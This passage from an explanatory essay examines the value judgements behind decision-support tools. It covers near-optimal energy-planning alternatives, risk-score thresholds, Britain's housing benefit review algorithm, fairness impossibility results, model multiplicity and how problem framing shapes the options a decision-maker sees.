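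In the wind and solar example, an extra $1 million replaces a quarter of a unit of wind, so the charge is $1 million ÷ 0.25, or $4 million per unit. With that charge, wind and solar cost the same, and the mixed plan is as cheap as any other. A government that preferred the mixed plan could then estimate the tax or subsidy that would lead competing firms to build it.

### Different technologies or different places

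People who object to a wind farm often object to where it is. Early MGA studies treated a whole country as one region, so they could not produce plans that put the same technology in different places. *Policy Decision Support for Renewables Deployment through Spatially Explicit Practically Optimal Alternatives* (Lombardi, Pickering and colleagues, 2020) introduced a variant called SPORES ("spatially explicit practically optimal results") and applied it to a carbon-free electricity system for Italy, divided into 20 regions. The cheapest plan raised Sardinia's share of Italian wind capacity from 11 to 19.5 per cent, although only 2.7 per cent of Italians live there.

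SPORES penalises each technology separately in each place. After every round, the program adds x/x_max to each penalty, where x is the capacity of that technology the latest plan builds there and x_max is the most that could be built there. Suppose the region in the earlier example can build wind farms in the north for $100 million per unit or in the south for $101 million. The cheapest plan puts all ten units in the north. A search that penalises wind as a whole still returns five units of northern wind and five of solar, because moving a turbine south does not reduce the penalty. A search that penalises only northern wind can return ten units in the south for $1,010 million. This plan looks identical to the cheapest one in a national summary, but residents of the north and south would see a large difference in where the turbines stand.

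For Italy, the researchers generated 178 plans at each of 5, 10 and 20 per cent slack. They separated "must-haves", which appear in every plan, from "real choices", which some plans leave out. Solar panels were the only must-have at all three levels. Onshore wind and bioenergy appeared in every plan at 5 per cent slack but not at higher levels, so whether a technology looks necessary depends partly on how much extra cost the analyst allows. At 10 per cent slack, avoiding 4 gigawatts of new bioenergy required 36 to 45 gigawatts of additional renewable capacity and about 6 gigawatts of storage.

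No search can find every option, and the choice of penalties determines which ones it misses. *What is redundant and what is not?* (Lombardi, Pickering and Pfenninger, 2022) compared four ways of setting the penalties in a model of the European power system with 97 locations. Each produced 210 plans within 10 per cent of the least cost. The strategies that produced the most varied mixes of technology gave fewer plans that spread wind farms out than the original SPORES penalties, which produced less varied mixes.

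The researchers then looked for plans that used no bioenergy and also concentrated wind farms at least 20 per cent less than the cheapest plan did. Two of the four strategies found such plans, and the other two found none. An analyst who had used only one of the unsuccessful strategies might have wrongly told a minister that Europe can give up bioenergy only by accepting large clusters of wind farms. Lombardi and colleagues recommend searching directly for a combination that seems impossible before claiming that it is.

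### Too many options

A more thorough search gives people more options to review. With five objectives, a front can contain hundreds of options, according to Osika and colleagues. Pickering, Lombardi and Pfenninger (2022), in *Diversity of options to eliminate fossil fuels and reach carbon neutrality*, produced 441 designs for the European energy system. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, produced 691 for a single university campus. Nobody can weigh so many plans one by one, so the list has to be shortened or summarised.

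Charts are the usual first step. A parallel coordinates plot gives each objective a vertical axis and draws each option as a line across all the axes, but it becomes hard to read with a few hundred options. Plotting the objectives in pairs is clearer, but five objectives need 10 plots and ten objectives need 45, and it is hard to follow one option from plot to plot. Other methods reduce many objectives to a two- or three-dimensional map, which distorts the distances between options. Better charts can help only up to a point, because an experiment by Dy and colleagues, cited by Osika and colleagues, found a limit to how many dimensions a decision-maker can consider together.

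Some programs sort the options into groups and show one from each. Which options they show depends on what counts as similar. Two school timetables with different start times may cost the same and disrupt the same number of families, but in different neighbourhoods. A program that groups options by their outcomes will treat the two as duplicates and may drop one, while a program that groups them by start times will keep both. Osika and colleagues describe a method by Ulrich that looks for groups of options that are similar in both outcome and design, and trades off one kind of similarity against the other. Other programs use decision trees to find simple rules, such as "no high school starts before 8:00", that separate the options a user likes from the rest.

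Analysts can also test each option against many possible futures, such as droughts or rapid growth in demand, and remove the options that fail too often. Someone has to decide which futures to include and what counts as failure.

Energy researchers often report ranges instead of plans, as when they separate must-haves from real choices. A range is easy to read, but it doesn't show how the parts of a plan depend on one another. A table might show that bioenergy can fall to zero and that wind farms can be widely spread, even though no plan in the set does both.

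Newer tools mostly add ways to look at the same sets. *ParetoLens* (2025) presents a visual system for exploring the output of evolutionary algorithms, which shows how the options are distributed and how they compare with chosen reference points. Ceyhan's ParetoChat adds a conversational way to explore them. Osika and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that researchers have rarely studied who the decision-makers are or what help they need, and neither tool solves that problem. Most of the charts suit engineers and researchers, and it is still largely unclear how to support a city council.

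### What people choose when they can choose

Some of the few studies in which people with a stake in the outcome worked with near-optimal plans are in energy planning. In Longyearbyen, a Norwegian settlement in the Arctic, Vågerö and colleagues (2025) gave participants an interactive tool for exploring a large set of such plans. The participants consistently moved away from the cheapest one, which suggests that cost was not their only concern. A tool that returned only the cheapest plan would have concealed this. The study provides less evidence about what their other concerns were because, as Bergup and colleagues point out, the researchers chose the performance measures and inferred people's preferences mainly from the technologies they selected. Someone who adds solar panels may want cleaner air or less dependence on imported fuel, or may prefer solar power for its own sake.

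*Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs* (Lombardi and Pfenninger, 2025) proposes using such selections to guide a second search. The program first generates a varied set of plans, and stakeholders pick their favourites without having to explain them. It then compares each favourite with the average plan and marks any feature that differs by at least 15 per cent. If a favourite has much more offshore wind than average, for example, the second search looks for more plans with a lot of it. A separate run looks for plans that combine all the compatible features, in the hope of finding compromises.

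The test used a model of Portugal and no real stakeholders. Lombardi and Pfenninger assumed five preferences, including low energy imports and little reliance on hydrogen, and for each one picked a plan at random from the 10 per cent that satisfied it best. To measure the chance of agreement, they scored every plan on all five preferences, weighted equally, and counted those within 25 per cent of the best score. About 1 per cent of the 260 original plans fell within that range, compared with about 18 per cent of the 270 new ones. One of the new compromise plans spread wind farms across many regions, whereas the comparable original plan put most of them in two.

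The results were worse for one assumed preference, which was for less construction. The new set contained fewer plans with little new infrastructure because the method raises or lowers the capacity of particular technologies, and raising it means building more. Expressing this preference would therefore have left people with fewer suitable plans. A stricter threshold for marking features reduced this problem but made the results worse for people who wanted less central planning.

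The increase from 1 to 18 per cent shows that the search can find more of the kind of option it is set to look for. It is weak evidence about agreement between people, because the same five preferences were used to guide the search and to grade its results, and they were weighted equally in advance. Lombardi and Pfenninger say that more middle-ground options make consensus possible but do not guarantee it.

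### Eleven stakeholders and 691 plans

For their campus study, Bergup and colleagues asked real people what they wanted. Ruhr University Bochum in Germany has to find a carbon-free supply of heat, electricity and cooling by 2045. In an earlier project on the same campus, stakeholders saw the cheapest plan and then helped to choose the slack and the features to vary. The stakeholders found the resulting set of plans hard to interpret, which is one reason Bergup and colleagues added a way to rank them.

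They first interviewed 16 people, including university managers, students, staff and outside energy experts. From the interviews they drew up eleven measures, such as running costs, exposure to energy price changes, the land needed on campus and the number of lorries delivering fuel. For most of these measures, they identified the technologies that raised it most and those that raised it least. The program then pushed each group up and down at slacks of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30 per cent. This produced 690 plans, some of them identical, in addition to the cheapest. For four of the measures, including investment cost and campus land, varying these groups gave a clearly wider range of results than varying one technology at a time.

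In a second round of interviews, 12 people described their priorities. Two of them answered jointly, which left eleven sets of preferences. The researchers asked for weights, but also whether a very good result on one measure could make up for a very bad result on another. Most participants rejected the full compensation that a weighted sum implies. The researchers therefore scored each plan with

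V = (Σwⱼvⱼ^γ)^(1/γ),

where vⱼ is the plan's value on measure j, from 0 to 1, and wⱼ is the weight. When γ is 1, this is an ordinary weighted sum. They used γ = 0.2, which penalises uneven results. With two equally weighted measures, a plan with values of 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.5 either way. A plan with 0.9 and 0.1 also scores 0.5 as a weighted sum, but only about 0.34 when γ is 0.2.

The cheapest of the 691 plans ranked between about 50th and 200th, depending on the stakeholder. Bergup and colleagues conclude that stakeholders seem willing to accept extra costs to improve other things. That is a fair reading, but even a rank of 200th is in the top 30 per cent. Ranks also depend on which other plans the program generated. If it had produced 50 near-copies of a popular plan, the cheapest plan could have fallen 50 places without anyone liking it less. Several plans scored almost equally well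 for each person, so the researchers compared everyone's top 10 per cent instead of their single favourites.

No plan was in the top 10 per cent for all eleven stakeholders, but every top-ranked plan made full use of a deep geothermal plant, despite its high construction cost, and of waste heat from the university's data centre. The plans differed mainly in how they supplied the remaining heat. The top plans for one stakeholder, who gave a high weight to investment costs, had far more biomethane boilers than anyone else's. Those for two others, who worried about price changes, made little use of heat pumps. People with similar rankings did not come from the same part of the university, so giving each institution a seat would not have been a reliable way to represent the different values.

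Given this result, a university could settle the geothermal plant and the data centre first and reserve its meetings for the boilers and heat pumps. But the result depends on what the model contains. Several stakeholders named technical reliability as an important objective, but the model could not measure it. They also suggested storing heat or recovering it from a nearby wastewater plant, but the researchers lacked the data to include either. One participant declined to give weights for the environmental objectives.

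### What the studies measure

Each of these studies measured something narrower than the quality of a decision. The Longyearbyen study recorded which plans people selected, Lombardi and Pfenninger counted plans that matched assumed preferences, and Bergup and colleagues calculated how plans ranked under stated preferences. Participants pay nothing when they choose a more expensive plan on a screen, and they might choose differently if the extra cost appeared on their own heating bills. A tool designed for exploring alternatives may also encourage people to move away from the starting point.

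Other studies report that participants learned something. *Engaging young people for a more inclusive national energy transition* (Guzik, 2025) lists earlier projects that involved stakeholders in energy modelling. In one, by Venturini and colleagues, building scenarios together led to a shared understanding of the possible futures. Such understanding is useful, because a group without it is likely to argue about the wrong things. But people can feel better informed without making better choices. Most of the people affected may also be absent, as in Bochum, where two students gave preferences on behalf of 37,600. A group that understands its options perfectly can still choose the one that puts the burden on those who are absent.

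Measuring whether a tool improves a contested choice is hard because there is no correct answer to compare the choice with. Dy and colleagues tested how charts affect the speed and accuracy of decisions, but accuracy makes sense only for tasks with a right answer, such as finding the cheapest option below a certain level of pollution. Researchers could still test parts of the process by giving similar groups the same problem with and without the tool. They could check whether people know what their chosen plan costs and who would bear the burden, whether they avoid dominated options, and whether they choose the same plan when the options appear in a different order. Fairness would need separate evidence, including the views of affected people who never used the tool.

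## Value choices in risk scores and predictions

A tool that returns one score for each person still leaves value choices to people, although it seems to leave much less open than one that returns 691 energy plans. Someone has to decide how high a score must be before anyone acts on it, and whether it is acceptable for the resulting errors to fall more heavily on one group than on another. Several models may also predict equally well but give the same person different scores, and then someone has to choose which model to use.

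### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a model estimates the probability p that a benefit claim is wrong, and an office must decide whether to review the claim. Reviewing a correct claim is a false alarm, with cost c_FP. Leaving a wrong claim alone is a miss, with cost c_FN. If correct decisions cost nothing, a review has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × c_FN. The office should therefore review the claim when

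p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for review is 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.2. A claim with a probability of 0.3 is therefore reviewed in an office that uses the four-to-one ratio, but not in one that weighs the errors equally. A more accurate model might give a better estimate than 0.3, but neither office could use it to determine which ratio is right.

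In criminal justice, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that missing a future reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly classing someone as high-risk. With a ratio of 2.6, the threshold for classing a defendant as high-risk is a 28 per cent chance of reoffending. With a ratio of 15, it is about 6 per cent. A defendant with a 15 per cent chance of reoffending is therefore low-risk under the first ratio and high-risk under the second. Better data on the harm that crime does might narrow the range, but any such ratio also requires a judgement about how much the liberty of someone who would not have reoffended is worth.

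People who argue about a cut-off are often arguing about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. COMPAS, the American risk tool, grades defendants from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica counted every score above 4 as high-risk when it investigated the tool, but some critics thought 7 a more suitable cut-off. Chouldechova replies that such a high cut-off produces error rates at odds with the evidence that misses are worse than false alarms.

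### Housing benefit reviews in Britain

Housing benefit helps people in Britain pay their rent. Local councils administer it under the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which in 2020 introduced a new score for every claim, based on the probability of a change in the claimant's circumstances. DWP's circular *A5/2020* (2020) told councils to carry out full reviews of the 400,000 claims with the highest scores, which meant those claimants had to supply all their details and evidence again. The department had secured money for exactly 400,000 reviews a year, at £21.43 each. "High risk" therefore described a claim's rank relative to other claims rather than a particular probability of error.

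When the number of reviews is fixed, the threshold for selection moves whenever the caseload changes. DWP's *A5/2022* (2022) explains that the volume of full reviews stayed constant while other caseloads shrank, because the department always selected the top 400,000. That was about one in five of the two million claimants reported in GB News' *DWP wrongly axes mum's housing benefit as council threatens eviction from property*. If 400,000 lower-scoring claimants left the benefit, the proportion selected would rise to one in four, although no remaining claimant would be more likely than before to have a wrong claim.

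The reviews found fewer errors than the department had expected. In a pilot with 16 councils, 64 per cent of reviews of high-risk claims led to a change in entitlement, compared with 22 per cent for medium-risk claims. According to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), 37, 34 and 37 per cent of reviewed claims were wrong in the next three years. The newspaper reports that more than 200,000 people with legitimate claims faced an investigation, which implies over 300,000 reviews in all. It also reports that councils spent about £4.4 million on checks that saved nothing, which at £21.43 each comes to about 205,000 reviews. Hatipoğlu, however, gives 200,000 as the number of claims the algorithm flagged.

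The fall from 64 per cent raises factual questions about the model and about how councils used it. DWP let councils pass over claims they had reviewed recently and, under certain conditions, claims from supported housing, so not every review went to a top-ranked claim. Whether a success rate of about a third is good enough is a value judgement. In 2021–22, every pound spent on these reviews returned £2.71 in savings. An average review cost £21.43 and saved about £58, a gain of about £37. Since 66 of every 100 reviews went to households with correct claims, the gain came to about £55 for each of those households. On these figures, whether someone should approve of the scheme depends on whether they value the time and worry of an unnecessary review at less than £55. The components DWP listed in its assessment of the first year were past overpayments, future overpayments prevented, overpayments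 that councils would have recovered anyway, and underpayments, but not the burden on claimants.

That burden is hard to measure because it varies so much. Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy* tells claimants that selection does not imply suspicion, but warns that the council will suspend their claim if they do not complete the review within a month. The Guardian also reports that an Information Commissioner's inquiry into 11 councils found no evidence that such tools had harmed claimants. Still, Local Government Lawyer's *Council agrees to pay £19k in housing benefit after unlawful termination* describes a mother in Wandsworth, London, whose council ended her award when she did not provide the proof of income and more than a year of benefit calculations it had asked for. She fell more than £20,000 behind with her rent, and the council later conceded that its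 decision was unlawful. Her lawyers' account, Cornerstone Barristers' *Local authority agrees to pay £19k in housing benefit*, says only that they suspected the algorithm had played a part.

Defining success also involves value choices. DWP's *Appendix A*, a set of answers to councils' questions, explains that the department built its risk model on reductions in benefit and left out increases because undetected reductions are far larger in total and counting both would complicate the measure. These are reasonable grounds for a department trying to save money, but a council trying to find families who receive too little would want a different ranking. Under the same answers, councils can count a review as successful if the claimant does not reply and the council then ends the claim. Some of the "wrong" claims in the statistics may therefore belong to people who were entitled to the money but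 did not reply.

Councils review the claims and decide what each person should receive, so the department is right, in defending the score, that it only supports councils in making the final award. But the score played a larger part in the original choice of whom to review. It has since lost most of that role. Under DWP's *A2/2026* (2026), the department funds councils to review all standard claims by people of pension age, except those who receive only a pension top-up called Savings Credit. The main test for a review is now a claimant's age, so the value choice lies in which category of claimants to review.

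### Why two fairness tests conflict

Applying the same risk-score threshold to everyone can still produce different error rates between groups. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the label meant the same for both groups because similar proportions of those who received it reoffended. Both findings were correct, and Chouldechova showed why they occurred together.

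Her argument uses four quantities. The base rate, p, is the proportion of a group that reoffends. Precision is the proportion of flagged people who reoffend, the miss rate is the proportion of reoffenders whom the tool does not flag, and the false alarm rate is the proportion of non-reoffenders whom it does flag. They are tied together by an identity:

false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

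Consider two groups of 1,000 people and a tool with a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4 in both.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 80 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False alarm rate | 40% | 10% |

In each group, three of every five people flagged as high-risk reoffend. Group 1 has more reoffenders, so more of its members are flagged, both correctly and wrongly, and the wrong flags are spread over fewer non-reoffenders. A non-reoffender in group 1 is therefore four times as likely as one in group 2 to be flagged.

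Any way of equalising the false alarm rates gives up something else. The tool could flag more people in group 2 until the false alarm rate there was also 40 per cent. With the miss rate unchanged, it would flag 120 reoffenders and 320 others, so only 27 per cent of the people flagged in group 2 would reoffend, compared with 60 per cent in group 1. Or the tool could flag fewer people in group 1 until the false alarm rate there was 10 per cent. To keep the same precision, it could flag only 50 non-reoffenders and 75 reoffenders, and would miss the other 425 reoffenders.

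The base rates in Chouldechova's COMPAS data, from Broward County in Florida, were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. If precision and miss rates are equal for both groups, the identity implies that the false alarm rate is about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The base rates are somewhat suspect, because tools of this kind usually count new arrests. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap in base rates is due to differences in policing.

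Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that does not depend on a cut-off. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, of the people with a score of 0.3, 30 per cent reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.
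- Balance for the positive class: reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. Let x be the average score of non-reoffenders and y the average score of reoffenders, each the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = py + (1 − p)x, which rearranges to p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x. This gives 1 − y = x for the group with a base rate of 50 per cent and 1 − y = 4x for the group with 20 per cent. Both equations hold only when x = 0 and y = 1, so every non-reoffender scores 0 and every reoffender scores 1. The proof applies whether or not a computer produced the scores, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that human judges face the same limit.

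The theorem does not settle which condition to give up, and there are serious arguments for keeping each one. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that without calibration, a judge has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently by group. Without balance, people who behave alike are treated differently because of how others in their group behave. How much this matters depends on how the label is used. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing rule that gives high-risk defendants the longest permitted penalty and everyone else the shortest. If these were 12 and 6 months, non-reoffenders in the two groups above would serve 8.4 and 6.6 months on average. But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help. Equal miss rates may then matter more than equal false alarm rates, because a miss withholds support from someone who needs it, while a false alarm gives support to someone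 who does not.

### How far approximate fairness helps

These results concern exact equality, which few people would insist on. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) instead allows precision, miss rates and false alarm rates to each differ between groups by a few percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points, it finds many combinations that meet all three tests, provided the groups' base rates differ by less than about 20 points.

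The Broward County base rates fall within that range. Suppose a tool had a precision of 70 per cent for Black defendants and 65 per cent for white defendants, with miss rates of 45 and 40 per cent. By Chouldechova's identity, the false alarm rates would be about 24.5 and 20.7 per cent, so the two groups would differ by no more than 5 points on any of the three measures. The conflict is much harder to avoid for the groups with base rates of 50 and 20 per cent.

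Bell and colleagues also looked for fair selections in five real datasets, covering tasks such as predicting loan defaults and exam results, and usually found some. For one Ukrainian exam outcome, no list length they tried satisfied all three tests, even though the base rates for women and men were only 6.4 points apart. Only about 7 per cent of students had that outcome, and rare outcomes make the tests harder to satisfy together. A second failure involved a gap of 18.4 points between rural and urban students.

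The evidence is weaker than it appears because the search program used everyone's true outcome to choose whom to select. It showed that a fair list existed, but not that a model could find one from the information available beforehand. The choice of tolerance is also a value judgement. About 1,800 of the Black defendants in Chouldechova's data did not reoffend, so a 5-point gap in false alarm rates would wrongly label about 90 more of them as high risk than equal rates would.

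Kleinberg and colleagues had already shown that a tool can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if the base rates are close to equal or the predictions are close to perfect. Bell and colleagues' findings are consistent with this, since a difference of 10 points may count as close when the tolerance is 5. This is a reason to calculate how severe the conflict is in a given case before treating it as unavoidable. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) similarly argues that impossibility results often overstate the trade-offs in practice.

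Another reply separates the score from the decision. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar showed in 2021 that some calibrated scores lead to decisions with equal error rates, and worked out when such scores exist. This is consistent with Chouldechova's result, because a calibrated score can have different precision in two groups above the same cut-off if the flagged people in one group have higher scores on average. With this method, a given score means the same thing in both groups, but a flag may not. The method is therefore more useful to a judge who sees the scores than to one who sees only "high" or "low".

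Adding more tests does not settle whether a model is fair either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that it is. Each criterion in the paper's framework compares an average between two groups, such as the proportion of people the tool selects. Two groups can match on every average in the list and still differ, just as two towns can have the same average income but very different numbers of poor people. Whenever the groups' data differ at all, the model violates some further criterion.

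The proof constructs that further criterion mathematically, however, and it may be one that nobody cares about. A school that checks the three or four inequalities its families object to may have done what matters, even though it has not certified fairness in every sense. Matsui Smola and Smola also show that well-chosen criteria reduce the largest difference that can remain. For models that hide part of the information about group membership, they derive a Pareto front between fairness and predictive power. The further apart the base rates are, the more fairness a designer must give up to keep the same predictive power.

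### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even after a decision-maker has fixed the threshold and the fairness test, more than one model may qualify. Models can be equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals, which researchers call "model multiplicity". An analyst can produce such models by leaving out one variable, training on a different year's records or changing the random numbers that start training.

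Group 2 in the table shows how large the disagreement can be. The tool flags 120 of the 200 reoffenders and 80 of the 800 non-reoffenders, so it is wrong about 160 people and right about 84 per cent. A second model could have the same figures and flag mostly different people. The original tool misses only 80 reoffenders, so at least 40 of the 120 that the second model flags must be people the original tool also flagged. The 80 non-reoffenders it flags could all be different. The two models would then flag only 40 people in common and disagree about 320 of the 1,000.

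If two models that make yes-or-no predictions have the same error rate, the proportion of people they disagree about can range from zero, if they make identical errors, to twice that rate, if they share none. Models trained on similar data usually share many errors, so the real figure should lie somewhere in between. Overall accuracy does not reveal it, but an analyst can find it by running both models on the same people.

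If one model flags a person and an equally accurate model clears them, the person has an understandable complaint when the first model is used, because accuracy is no reason to choose it over the second. Every procedure has borderline cases, and two human officials would disagree as well, but people can ask officials for their reasons and appeal to a different official. If one model scores everybody, the same arbitrary choice may count against the same person each time.

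If the models are equally accurate, an agency must choose between them on other grounds. One natural choice is the model with the smallest gap in error rates between groups, because choosing it does not reduce accuracy. An agency that kept a model with a larger gap could no longer defend it as necessary for good prediction. Others may care more about whether claimants can understand the model, or whether it avoids certain personal data. The housing benefit model used claimants' age and gender, among other characteristics, and DWP explained that this set gave the most efficient predictions. That explanation would not justify using gender if a model without it predicted equally well.

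"Equally accurate" also needs a definition. On a test with 1,000 people, a measured accuracy of 84 per cent has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a small difference between models may be due to chance. An analyst who treats every model within one point of the best as a candidate is setting a slack, as energy modellers do with cost. A larger slack gives more room to reduce unequal errors or drop sensitive data, but it allows more mistakes overall. How much accuracy to give up for those aims is a value judgement, and the analyst has no special authority to make it. The decision-maker could set the slack and the criterion for choosing between candidates before seeing them. This would also make it harder to pick a model for favouring a particular group.

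An agency can handle the disagreement without settling on a single model. It can average several models, which makes each score depend less on accidents of training but hides how much the models differed. It can choose a model by lottery so that nobody always loses, though a claimant may find a lottery harder to accept than a mistake. Or it can act automatically only where the models agree and send the other cases to officials. In the example above, officials would receive up to 320 cases per 1,000 people and would need their own standard for deciding them.

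Councils faced a similar choice with housing benefit. Some had used their own risk indicators before 2020, when DWP told them to follow the national score instead. Using a single score means similar claims are treated alike across the country, but its errors also affect claims everywhere. For 2026–27, DWP lets councils ignore the order of the scores and use local knowledge to find the largest changes in benefit, so similar households may now be reviewed sooner or later depending on where they live.

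## Value judgements made before the options arrive

A school board that receives a list of timetables can choose only from that list. Before the board sees it, an analyst has to state the problem, pick objectives and measures, set constraints and a slack, collect data, and decide how many options to show and in what order. Each of these steps can add or remove options, and most involve a judgement about what matters.

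### Stating the problem

If the task is to find the opening hours that need the fewest buses, every option is a timetable. If the task is to let teenagers sleep longer without spending more on transport, the options might also include passes for the city's ordinary buses.

De Marchi, Lucertini and Tsoukiàs (2014), in *From Evidence-Based Policy Making to Policy Analytics*, describe this step in public policy. French law requires a plan to reduce the risk around each hazardous factory, for example by demolishing nearby houses or diverting a railway. The prefect, who represents the government locally, decides at the start which areas, infrastructure and types of accident the plan will consider. If the prefect leaves out the railway, the experts will not propose moving it, however good their later measurements are.

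Analysts also choose objectives out of professional habit. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024) write in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* that when a firm asks for the best delivery routes, analysts tend to minimise distance or time. They rarely consider where the driver wants to stop for lunch. This omission mattered less when people planned routes by hand, because nobody could find the shortest route and the slack in the schedule left time for breaks. An efficient algorithm removes that slack, so an objective left out of the model can suffer more as the algorithm improves.

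### Adding a third objective

In the earlier school example, timetable B was cheaper than D and disrupted fewer families, so B dominated D. Suppose the analyst also counts the pupils who start before 8:00.

| Timetable | Cost ($ million) | Families disrupted (thousands) | Pupils starting before 8:00 (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| B | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 13 | 5 | 0 |
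| E | 15 | 2.5 | 4 |

No other timetable dominates D any longer, because D is the only one with no early starts. All five are now on the Pareto front, although none of them has changed. A board that saw only the earlier front would not have learned that it could end early starts for $13 million.

D may even be the best choice. Compared with B, it costs $1 million more and disrupts 2,000 more families, but it spares 4,000 pupils an early start. A board that would pay $1,000 to spare a family the disruption should prefer D to B if it would also pay more than $750 to spare a pupil the early start. Such a board should also prefer D to the other three timetables.

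An extra objective can remove an option from the front only by breaking a tie, as when two timetables cost the same and disrupt the same number of families but one has more early starts. Including every objective that anyone mentions may therefore leave the board with a list too long to use, so it is not a neutral solution.

### Measures, constraints and slack

The analyst must also decide how to measure each objective. Suppose D avoids early starts by opening many high schools at 8:05. Paediatricians recommend 8:30. If the analyst counts pupils who start before then, the figures might be 7,000 under D and 6,000 under B, and B would dominate D again.

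A constraint removes options outright. If nobody may start before 8:00, only D remains. If a timetable may disrupt at most 4,000 families, D and A are ruled out. Some constraints describe physical facts, such as that a bus cannot be in two places at once, while others are preferences stated as limits. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the board would accept a small breach for a large enough gain. If it would, stating the preference as a limit has hidden a trade-off from the people entitled to make it.

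A slack works in the same way. The cheapest timetable costs $10 million, so a slack of 20 per cent admits only A and B. Raising the slack to 30 per cent adds D, 50 per cent adds E, and 60 per cent adds C. The result also depends on which costs the analyst includes. If the district spends another $90 million on transport whichever timetable it picks, and the analyst counts that spending, the totals range from $100 million to $106 million. A slack of 5 per cent then admits every timetable except C, whereas on the original figures it admits only A.

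### Data and display

In *Doing AI*, Meyer (2024) describes the development of decision support as a series of human decisions, many of them unspecified, and notes that data record only parts of reality. Suppose, for example, that B would also disrupt 2,500 families who never answered the district's survey, and D would not affect them. B would then disrupt 5,500 families in all, compared with 5,000 under D, so it would not dominate D even on the two original objectives.

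Assumptions can fill gaps in the data without anyone noticing. Some water planners use a "scenario-neutral" method, which tests a plan against many combinations of rainfall, population growth and other factors without treating any combination as more likely than another. According to the science magazine Eos, Quinn and colleagues object that planners using this method still assume a range for each factor and a relationship between the factors, and that these assumptions may not be neutral.

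Finally, the analyst decides what appears on the screen. If the screen has room for three timetables, a list sorted by cost shows A, B and D, while one sorted by disruption shows C, E and B. Rounding can also remove options. If the program ignores differences of less than 1,000 families, E no longer counts as less disruptive than B, so the program drops E because it costs $3 million more and has the same number of early starts.

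The analyst and the decision-maker may each assume the other has checked these choices. Bellenguez and colleagues warn that dividing responsibility between the two can leave nobody responsible for some issues.

### Four versions of a flood problem

In *Rival framings*, Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017) tested how much the formulation of a problem matters, using the Red River in Vietnam as their case. The river's four largest reservoirs generate electricity, supply water to farms and protect Hanoi from floods. Full reservoirs generate more power, but emptier ones can hold back more floodwater. The researchers wrote four formulations of the problem and computed an approximate Pareto front for each.

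The first version was designed for a very cautious operator, as the agriculture ministry wanted. It gave a small penalty to water levels at Hanoi above 6 metres and a steeply rising one to levels above 11.25 metres, because the dikes are 13.4 metres high. The program averaged the penalty over each of 50 simulated 20-year periods and minimised the worst of these averages.

The second version replaced this penalty with two flood objectives. One was to minimise the peak water level exceeded in only 1 per cent of 1,000 single-year simulations, which corresponds to a flood expected once in a hundred years. This level also had to stay below the top of the dikes. The other objective was to shorten the periods when the river stood above 6 metres.

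Despite its steep penalty, the first version favoured electricity. Its plans kept the reservoirs fuller, and several did not protect Hanoi against the hundred-year flood. This was largely because the program averaged damage across years. A plan that causes $1 million of damage every year for 20 years has the same average as one that causes $20 million in a single year and nothing in the others, so the program did little to avoid the second. The second version's plans protected the city against the hundred-year flood but produced less power.

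The second version also showed a conflict that was not visible in the first. Operators have to release water earlier to keep the highest floods down. The river then stays moderately high for longer, which puts sustained pressure on the dikes. With a single flood objective, people cannot see this trade-off or choose between its two sides.

The remaining two versions optimised average power and water supply, and one also optimised for steady power production from year to year. The plans with the steadiest production produced much less power on average. Quinn and colleagues found that guarding against the worst 1 per cent of years reduced the variation while lowering the average less.

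This result is partly due to technique rather than values. Nobody had asked for a flood objective that favoured electricity, and the first version's damage estimates proved unreliable when the researchers tested the plans on a much larger set of simulated river flows. But whether to guard against bad years or do well on average is a value choice, and so is the level of flood protection, where Quinn and colleagues assumed what stakeholders would want. Consultation had not prevented the problem with the flood objective, since a Vietnamese government committee had suggested the penalty formula. Running several versions and comparing the results revealed the problem, but the last three versions took 1.7 million hours of computing time.

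### Can an adviser stay neutral?

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether experts can keep such choices free of values. *Inductive risk*, an article in the journal *Theoria*, states the "value-free ideal" as the rule that scientists should avoid significant non-epistemic (moral, social or political) value judgements, as far as possible, when making genuinely scientific choices.

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that scientists cannot avoid making value judgements. They accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting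 a hypothesis "inductive risk".

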